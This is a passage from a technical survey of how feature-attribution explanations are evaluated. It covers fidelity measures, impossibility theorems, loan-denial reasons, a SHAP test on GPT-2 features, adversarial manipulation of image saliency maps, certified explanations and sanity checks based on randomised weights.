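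For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. They also find that moderately smoothing an explanation can reduce both its infidelity and its sensitivity. Some explainers are trained to optimise measures like these, so a good score on the same measure is weak evidence.

All five formulas have the problem that led to ROAR. They run the original model on altered inputs, and the alteration itself may affect the output.

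### When either of two features is enough

The measures also give different results when features can replace one another. One example is explaining the output at (1, 1) of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the explanation selects x₁ alone, keeping x₁ preserves the output of 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Removing x₁ also leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value. Selecting both features keeps sufficiency at 0 and raises comprehensiveness to 1. The two explanations are therefore equally good by sufficiency, and x₁ alone is shorter, but a comprehensiveness of 1 requires selecting both features.

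Infidelity gives a third answer, which depends on the perturbations. If we only remove one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the best scores are (0, 0), which give neither feature credit. If we also remove both features together, and weight all three perturbations equally, the best scores are (1/3, 1/3). These still have an infidelity of 1/9, because they predict a drop of 1/3 for each single removal, where the true drop is 0, and 2/3 for the joint removal, where the true drop is 1.

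Insertion and deletion scores can differ in whether they reflect a ranking mistake. Suppose we add a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores. The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ is then worse than x₁, x₂, x₃ because it puts the useless feature ahead of a useful one. The insertion score is 1 for both rankings, since x₁ alone brings the output back to 1. The deletion score is 2/3 for the worse ranking and 1/3 for the better one, so only the deletion score reflects the mistake.

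### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different list of feature scores does best on each of three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their model has four features that are either present or absent, and its output is 20 when all four are present. Removing just one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three lists of scores, using single removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other two measures.

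| Scores | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The model isn't especially strange, because adding a feature never lowers its output.

The first list has a perfect infidelity score because it exactly matches the four single drops. But x₁ matters mostly when the other features are present. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ gives an output of just 1, while keeping only x₂ and x₃ gives 7. In a model that adds up its features' contributions, each feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present, so the true contributions score best on all three measures. The conflict over the best explanation therefore comes from interactions between features, which are common in deep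 networks.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. Researchers could have rival concepts of faithfulness, measure the same quantity with different amounts of error, or fill in a shared but incomplete concept in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features alone doesn't determine what that claim is. Selecting x₁ in the either-or model could mean that x₁ is enough for the output, which is true, or that the output depends on x₁, which is false when x₂ is present.

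On this view, a measure involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. No experiment can show that one set of choices is the real meaning of fidelity. The choices have to fit what people will use the explanation for. This argument is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test different claims. It is less persuasive as a defense of measures with ordinary defects, such as leaking masks. Shanklin and colleagues also leave retraining tests like ROAR outside their framework.

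### Reasons for refusing credit

Their main case is the notice giving the reasons for refusing a loan. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. It does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons, and the creditor does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by feature score, and its researchers use a version of the Shapley value. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

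Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong for the applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

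Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in the either-or case. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices is a reason against using the Shapley ranking but does not determine which rule should replace it.

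They have a stronger argument for the choice of reference. The notice explains why the creditor refused the applicant instead of approving the loan, so a profile near the approval threshold is a better comparison than an excellent one. The bank's method allows such a profile, but its published example uses one at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

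A loan applicant wants to know how the decision would change if part of the application changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that scores from common methods may be no help in answering such questions.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the axiom that fixes what the scores must add up to. Linearity means that if the features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get if the method considered it alone. The theorem also assumes a mildly rich class of possible models. Under these conditions, without strong assumptions about the data or how the model learned, we cannot conclude that the scores let a user predict the model's response to a changed input better than random guessing.

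Let a(x) = x and b(x) = 3x − 2x², with input x = 1 and baseline x = 0. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output of a to 1.1 but lowers the output of b to 0.88. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether raising x will raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the decision, and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the snow behind the wolves. They also show that the same methods still lead to wrong inferences with significant probability when the models are too simple for the main theorem to apply.

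The scores can be correct even where the theorem applies. In the example, a score of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between input and baseline in both models, and the mistake is using it to predict something else. The theorem applies only to methods with the two properties. The plain gradient lacks completeness, and at x = 1 it is 1 for a and −1 for b, so it correctly gives the effect of small changes. A user who can run the model at x = 1.1 doesn't need a score to find this effect. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the main theorem is about what people can infer from methods that satisfy two of them.

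*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about strongly correlated features. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, as with the copies A and D above. If they do, no single ranking of the pair can be faithful to both models. Averaging over many models gives the correlated features similar scores, but the result no longer ranks one above the other. This problem concerns stability across retrained models, which is different from low sensitivity to changes in the input.

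### A test inside a language model

Researchers now also apply feature scores to the internal parts of language models, where they can intervene directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's internal activity as a list of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once.

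They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews by these features. They scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from its average. Then they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. As a control, they first ran GPT-2's activity through the autoencoder without changing any feature, so that they would not mistake the autoencoder's errors for effects of the change.

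The table shows rank correlations between scores and measured effects for 116 features. "Importance" compares only sizes, and "direction" takes signs into account. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Classifier and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear, the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
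| Small network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network, gradient times distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but almost none of the direction of their effects. On the small network, the three methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so agreement among methods is poor evidence that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests on the linear classifier were significant, but all three methods give identical scores for a linear model, so there were only four separate results, two of them significant.

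The scores in the table are averages over many sentences. On single sentences, counting only active features, SHAP did better on direction than it did on average (0.14 versus −0.31 for the linear classifier), but no better on importance.

These low correlations do not prove that SHAP misrepresents the function it explained. The scores explain the small classifiers, while the interventions measure GPT-2's word choice. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to learn whether the features matter in the language model. But as with ROAR, the model tested is not the one explained, so the low correlations may partly reflect differences between the two models. The results also cover only one layer and one task, and no correlation survived correction in repeated tests on random samples of 20 features.

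In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP identified the affected features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the change had reached the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They therefore warn against concluding that no feature was responsible just because removing one has no effect.

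## Attacked images: explanations that change while the prediction stays

Fidelity tests examine the explanation of one input at a time. An explanation method can pass them and still give a completely different explanation for a second input that no person could tell from the first. The demand for low sensitivity comes largely from experiments in which researchers deliberately created such pairs.

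*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical example. A model classifies a pathology image as malignant, and a clinician uses the explanation to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the image moves the high scores to another part of the tissue, the prediction is still right but the biopsy comes from the wrong place. The clinician would have little reason to suspect a problem, because the predicted label stays the same.

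The attacks targeted explanations of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The explanations came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. In the main comparison, no pixel value could change by more than 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some attacks aimed to lower the scores of the most important pixels, some to move the centre of the high scores as far as possible, and some to raise the scores of a chosen region. In one example of the last kind, SqueezeNet still recognised a trailer truck, but the high scores had moved to a cloud above it.

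Ghorbani and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after each change. Each image had about 50,000 pixels, so two random selections of 1,000 would overlap by about 2%. Random noise that moved each pixel up or down by 8 reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. The deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more than the noise did, yet they left the predicted label unchanged and hardly affected the model's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, although explanations of its smaller images changed less.

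The overlap probably exaggerates the effect of noise. Neighbouring pixels often have similar scores, so noise can swap one for another in the top 1,000 while the same part of the image stays highlighted. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise barely altered the overall shape of the maps. The distance the centre of the scores moved was a better guide to how different two maps looked to a person, and the attack aimed at the centre changed the maps most visibly. Yeh and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Zhang and co-authors with the same basic finding, that an imperceptible change to an image can significantly alter its explanation.

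### Copying the explanation of another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the altered explanation should look like. They picked two photographs at random, such as a cat and a dog, and changed the dog's photograph until its explanation resembled the cat's. The network was VGG-16, another standard ImageNet classifier, and they repeated this for 100 images with each of six methods:

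- the gradient
- the gradient multiplied by the input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backprop
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels
- Pattern Attribution, which weights the backward signal by patterns learned from data

The predicted class stayed the same in every case, and the vector of class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues set no fixed limit on how much each pixel could change. They checked afterwards, with three similarity measures and by eye, that the changed photographs were very close to the originals and that the new explanations closely matched their targets. The attack also worked on explanations of three other ImageNet networks and of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

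They claim in their abstract that explanations can be manipulated "arbitrarily". This goes somewhat beyond their measurements, where every target was the explanation of another photograph, although they also show one example whose target was a written message. Both teams had full access to the networks, so the experiments don't show how easily an outsider could do the same. The basic finding is no longer controversial, and Sarpong and Commey call it well documented in their 2026 survey. A model's owner can also alter the model itself so that its explanations mislead.

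### How a gradient can turn while the output stays

As the four-feature example showed, changing the input can't alter the gradient explanation of a linear model. But even a model with two features and one corner is vulnerable. Let f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two features.

At (1.00, 0.99) the larger feature is x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The output is 1.00 at both points. Each feature has moved by only 0.01, but all the credit has passed from x₁ to x₂. The gradient jumps where x₁ and x₂ are equal, but the output doesn't, because both features have the same value there.

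Deep networks have many such corners. Image classifiers are usually built with the relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function max(x₁, x₂) can itself be written with a relu, as x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). Each relu in a network adds a boundary where the gradient can change abruptly.

The number of features matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation that a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can therefore add up to a large change in the gradient if they all push it in the same direction. Their simplest example of a vulnerable model, a weighted sum followed by a curved function, S = g(w·x), is not vulnerable by their own measures. Its gradient is w multiplied by the number g′(w·x), so changing the input scales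 every score by the same factor. This preserves the ranking and each feature's share of the total, and Ghorbani and colleagues compare shares in their experiments. For the explanation to flip, a model needs at least two parts that respond to different features, as in the max example.

They also show why an attack can change the explanation without changing the prediction. In a model with two layers, the direction that most changes the explanation is generally different from the direction that most changes the output. They measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the directions can be perpendicular. An attacker can then move an image along the first direction without moving it along the second.

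Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line that joins points of equal height on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so as an input moves along the surface, the output stays constant while the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For max(x₁, x₂), the contour for an output of 1 is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

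For two inputs p and p₀ on the same surface and close together, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface, and λ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby. By the first inequality, the explanation can turn by no more than λ times d. The second inequality applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the relu, and C depends on the network's weights. A larger β makes the softplus follow the relu more closely, which sharpens its corner and raises the bound. A true relu has an infinitely sharp corner, so this gives no finite bound for relu networks.

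Replacing the relu in the max example with a softplus shows the bound at work. The bound in the last column uses λ.

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in h | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13 |

At β = 1 the corner is so round that the gradient hardly turns. At β = 1,000 the gradient almost reverses direction, and the bound is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The theorem covers only the gradient method, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for methods such as LRP. Rounding the corners is one remedy, and it is closely related to averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input.

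### Measuring sensitivity

Two measures are common. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r,

where Φ(f, x) is the list of scores for model f at input x. The local Lipschitz measure, which they credit to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input that produced it:

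max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same y.

In the max example, the nearest point to (1.00, 0.99) where the gradient flips is about 0.007 away. With r = 0.005, both measures are 0 for the gradient explanation. With r = 0.01, max-sensitivity is 1.41 and the Lipschitz measure is about 200, which is 1.41 divided by 0.007. For the input (1.000, 0.999), ten times closer to the flip, max-sensitivity is still 1.41 but the Lipschitz measure is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the input approaches the corner. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it is finite whenever the scores are.

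Max-sensitivity depends heavily on r, as the jump from 0 to 1.41 shows. Halving every score halves both measures without making the explanation any steadier, so comparing two methods is fair only if their scores have similar sizes. Neither definition requires the model's output to stay the same.

Nobody can check every point within a given radius of an image, so Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by sampling. They draw random points within that radius, recompute the explanation at each one and keep the largest change. The estimate can't exceed the true maximum but may fall far below it.

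With two features and r = 0.01, about 9% of random points around (1.00, 0.99) lie beyond the flip, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. If we add 98 features that the model ignores, the true max-sensitivity is still 1.41, but fewer than one random point in a trillion lies beyond the flip, because a random step in 100 dimensions moves only slightly in the one direction that crosses the flip. An estimate from 50 samples would almost certainly be 0.

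Real networks have so many corners that even random noise changes their explanations, as the SqueezeNet results show. The deliberate attacks in the same experiment changed them much more, which gives some idea of how much random sampling can miss. An attack usually comes closer to the true maximum because it searches for the worst direction, but it still gives only a lower limit, since a better attack may exist.

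### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

One can object that the gradient makes no mistake in the max example. At (1.00, 0.99), a slight increase in x₁ raises the output and a slight increase in x₂ does not. At (0.99, 1.00), the reverse is true. An explanation that stayed the same would misdescribe the effect of small changes at one of the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues write that their attacks do not show the explanation methods to be broken, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs. They attribute the fragility to the network. Yeh and colleagues add that forcing sensitivity down could reduce fidelity and push an explanation towards a meaningless constant.

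Agarwal and co-authors replied in 2022 that researchers should measure the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model. For f(x) = x², moving from 1 to 1.1 raises the gradient, which is the explanation here, by 0.2 and the output by 0.21. The ratio is about 1, so most of the change in the explanation reflects the change in the output. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues similarly criticize existing measures for largely ignoring differences in the model's output. They want a measure that exposes weaknesses in the explanation method rather than the network, so they propose a new definition of similar inputs and use generative networks to produce them.

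This reply covers cases where the model's output also changes, but not the max example, where the output stays the same and the relative change is therefore infinite. Comparing the model's internal activity instead helps little, since the value of relu(x₁ − x₂) falls only from 0.01 to 0. Under either comparison the flip counts as unjustified, although the gradient is correct at both inputs. The model's slope does change abruptly, but if researchers measured the explanation's change against the change in slope, the gradient method could never fail, because its scores are the slope.

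It is more informative to compare several methods on the same pair of inputs:

| Method, with (0, 0) as the baseline where one is needed | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Integrated Gradients flips as well, because the feature that is larger at the input is larger all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 1, and adding it second raises it by 0.01, for an average of 0.505. The Shapley scores hardly change when the two features swap places. Both methods satisfy completeness, so that axiom gives no reason to prefer either one.

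The model therefore makes a flip possible, but whether the explanation flips depends on the method. Someone who wants to know the effect of slightly increasing one feature needs the gradient, even if it flips. For a clinician who wants to know which evidence supports a diagnosis, the nearly equal Shapley scores are more useful, because they show that either feature alone would give almost the same output. The objection is a reason to use the gradient for describing small changes, but most readers of a saliency map aren't looking for that.

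Even the Shapley scores look unstable if we compare only the top feature, which switches from x₁ to x₂. A test based on the top k features can't distinguish this switch between nearly tied features from a complete change in the scores.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

An explanation that withstands every known attack may still fail against a stronger one. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the explanation. The earliest such guarantees for images covered the explanation map as a whole. One example is a guaranteed minimum overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after any small change to the image.

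Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a separate guarantee for each pixel. They add random noise to 100 copies of an image, explain each copy and record whether each pixel is among the top K% of scores. If a statistical test shows that a pixel gets the same answer, in or out, with a probability above 75%, the pixel receives a certificate. Otherwise the method abstains. The radius of the guarantee is

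R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 0.10,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the 75% threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The idea is that moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. A move of length R can lower a probability of 75% to 50% at worst, so up to that point the pixel's majority answer can't change. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

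The radius limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value), whereas Ghorbani and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image moves each value by less than 0.0003. Their limit of 8 steps out of 255 is about 0.03, more than 100 times as much. On this assumption, the guarantee would not cover an attack that changed every pixel by the full 8 steps.

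Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that two of them had classified with high confidence. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and two related methods had almost no certified pixels when scores were computed at the input layer. LRP did much better, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the effects, did best. All methods did better when scores were computed at the last spatial layer, which gives a much coarser map.

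Two of those coarse results have the same problem as the constant explanation. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and Guided Backprop had very high certification rates because they produced almost the same grid-like pattern every time. In a second test, Anani and colleagues put four photographs in a two-by-two grid and checked whether the top pixels fell on the photograph of the class in question, and the two methods did no better than chance. LRP and RISE had the best balance of certification, localisation and fidelity.

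To get this guarantee, the user must run the explanation method 100 times per image, which takes a lot of compute for a method like RISE that already runs the model many times. The certificates apply only to the new map built from the noisy copies, so the original explanation remains as easy to attack as before. They also cover only whether a pixel is in the top K%, not the size of its score.

### Guarantees for selected features

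Other "stability" guarantees concern changes to the mask while the input is fixed. An explanation is stable in this sense if the model's prediction stays the same when the user adds a few more features to the selected ones. This property is closer to sufficiency than to low sensitivity. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the network recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches of a photograph that LIME selected, but predicted a coral reef after the researchers added three more patches.

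An earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), guarantees that adding up to r features will not change the prediction. It replaces the classifier with an average of its outputs over randomly masked inputs, in which each feature survives with probability λ. The guarantee holds for r up to (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ), where p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two most likely classes. Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, the guarantee covers at most one added feature at λ = 0.5 and two at λ = 0.25. The 2023 paper describes the loss of accuracy as small, but Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly as λ decreased. The guarantee also holds only for the averaged classifier, so a user has to deploy it instead of the original.

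Jin and colleagues keep the original classifier and weaken the guarantee. They define the stability rate as the share of all additions of up to r features to an explanation's selection that leave the prediction unchanged, and estimate it from random additions. With 150 samples, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with at least 90% confidence, whatever the model and the value of r. In their tests on images, LIME and SHAP selections had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods. On a language model, the differences between methods were less clear.

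Even when the rate is high, an attacker may find an addition that changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add up to three more. If all 150 random additions preserve the prediction, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of possible additions change it. That could be about 8,000 additions, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their certificates as "statistical rather than robustly adversarial".

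## Randomised networks: testing whether an explanation depends on the model

An explanation can meet a stability guarantee by staying the same, and the constant explainer showed that this is possible without any access to the model. To test for sanity, researchers change the model instead and check that the scores change too. In the four-feature example, swapping two weights was enough. With a trained image classifier, researchers replace the weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned. If the explanation looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on that learning.

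Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the paper that Liang and colleagues cite for the sanity property.

### Random weights and random labels

In the model test, Adebayo and colleagues explain an image with the trained network, replace the output layer's weights with random ones and explain the image again. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain, a procedure they call cascading randomisation. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and leave the others unchanged.

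In the data test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network memorised its training images, getting more than 95% of them right, but did no better than chance on new images. It had learned no general relation between the shape of a digit and its label, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

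| Network | Images | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | Random weights, in 17 steps |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes) | Random weights, random labels |
| Fully connected network | MNIST and Fashion MNIST | Random weights, random labels |
| Inception v4 | X-rays from a contest to estimate children's bone age | Random weights, all at once |

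They compared old and new maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations of the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small patches. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of an image. As a calibration, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures were almost exactly zero.

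The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. For one X-ray, the Guided Backprop map from a completely random network looked almost the same as the trained network's map. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure used, which soon led to a dispute.

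### Outlines without a model

Maps that fail the test can still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, the kind of program that Hooker and colleagues used as a control in ROAR. An edge detector involves no model or training, so it can't explain a prediction, yet its pictures were strikingly similar to the maps of some explanation methods. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a bird, and sees the bird's outline in the map, may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They conclude that looking at maps is not enough to tell those that fail the test from those that pass.

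"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a one-layer network to explain why gradients can show outlines even when the weights are random. The network slides a small filter over the image, applies a relu at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which nearby relus are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same ones are active everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active relus can change, and the gradient changes with it.

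A single row of pixels is enough to check this by hand. Suppose the filter takes each pixel, adds twice its left neighbour and subtracts twice its right neighbour, and the row has a long stretch of 1s followed by a long stretch of 5s. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 everywhere except at the four pixels around the step, where it is −1, −2, 2 and 3, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

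The gradient is also correct here, since the untrained filter does respond differently at the step. So when a trained and a random network produce similar maps, the method's output may not depend on the weights, or the two networks may respond to the same places. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), leans towards the second possibility. It conjectures that the lower layers dominate the explanations and that the architecture largely determines what those layers compute, even before training.

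### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

For one family of methods, the fault clearly lies in the method. A program computes a gradient by working back from the output to the pixels, one layer at a time. Methods such as LRP and Guided Backprop change the rules for this backward pass, usually to get cleaner maps. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows how the changed rules can lose the information from the upper layers.

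Several of these methods pass only positive contributions down. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose that each layer has two neurons and passes two thirds of a neuron's score to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. Explanations of two different classes start from opposite scores:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
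| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The last layer can then change only the overall scale of the map, even though that layer determines the predicted class.

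They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images. Guided Backprop, the common settings of LRP, PatternAttribution and four other methods produced similar maps even after several layers were randomised. These methods also gave almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the true one. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In one example, LRP highlighted practically the same pixels of a photograph for "Persian cat" and for "King Charles spaniel".

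DeepLIFT was the only method with modified rules that passed. It lets positive and negative scores influence each other during the backward pass, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. This is good evidence for their explanation. The explanation doesn't apply directly to Guided Backprop, which applies a relu to the gradient itself, so its backward pass is no longer a chain of matrix multiplications. For that method, they cite Nie and co-authors, who found that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

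Their results add many failures to the original list. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even when the early layers were random. The original pictures therefore overstated the problem, although the corrected maps still do not depend on the last layer.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable reading. It argues that such maps represent the input information used in the decision and should not be read as scores of the inputs. If so, they may still be useful as pictures, but they aren't feature-importance explanations in the sense of the 2020 list.

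### Black pixels and missing signs

The workshop paper reported that Integrated Gradients explanations barely changed on MNIST when the network was randomised. Two of the method's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), attributed this result to the analysis dropping the signs of the scores and including pixels whose scores could not have changed.

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the image and in the baseline. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation whatever the two networks do. For example, the scores of the linear models f and g from the first example, (4, 2, 0.1, 0) and (0, 2, 0.1, 4), have a rank correlation of −0.8. Adding 16 black pixels, which score zero under both models, raises it to 0.53.

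On 50 MNIST images, the unsigned correlation stayed near 1 as Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. The correlation of 0.4 remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's own value, which randomising the network does not change. Multiplying one image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two results with a correlation of 0.42.

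Integrated Gradients therefore passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, at least on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues responded to the criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting correlations with and without signs. But many published heat maps show only the size of the scores, so viewers see the version that hardly changes when the network is randomised. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

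### When the right explanation is the same for both networks

An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A good explanation of a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a good explanation of a random network may do the same, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that we learn little about an explanation method when its maps for the two networks are similar on such a task. ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since most of its photographs show one centred object.

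They treat the task as a confounder, meaning a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns. To control for it, they define the effect of training on the explanation of an image x as an average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ Pr(t | x) · [Φ(fₜ, x) − Φ(f′, x)], summed over the tasks t.

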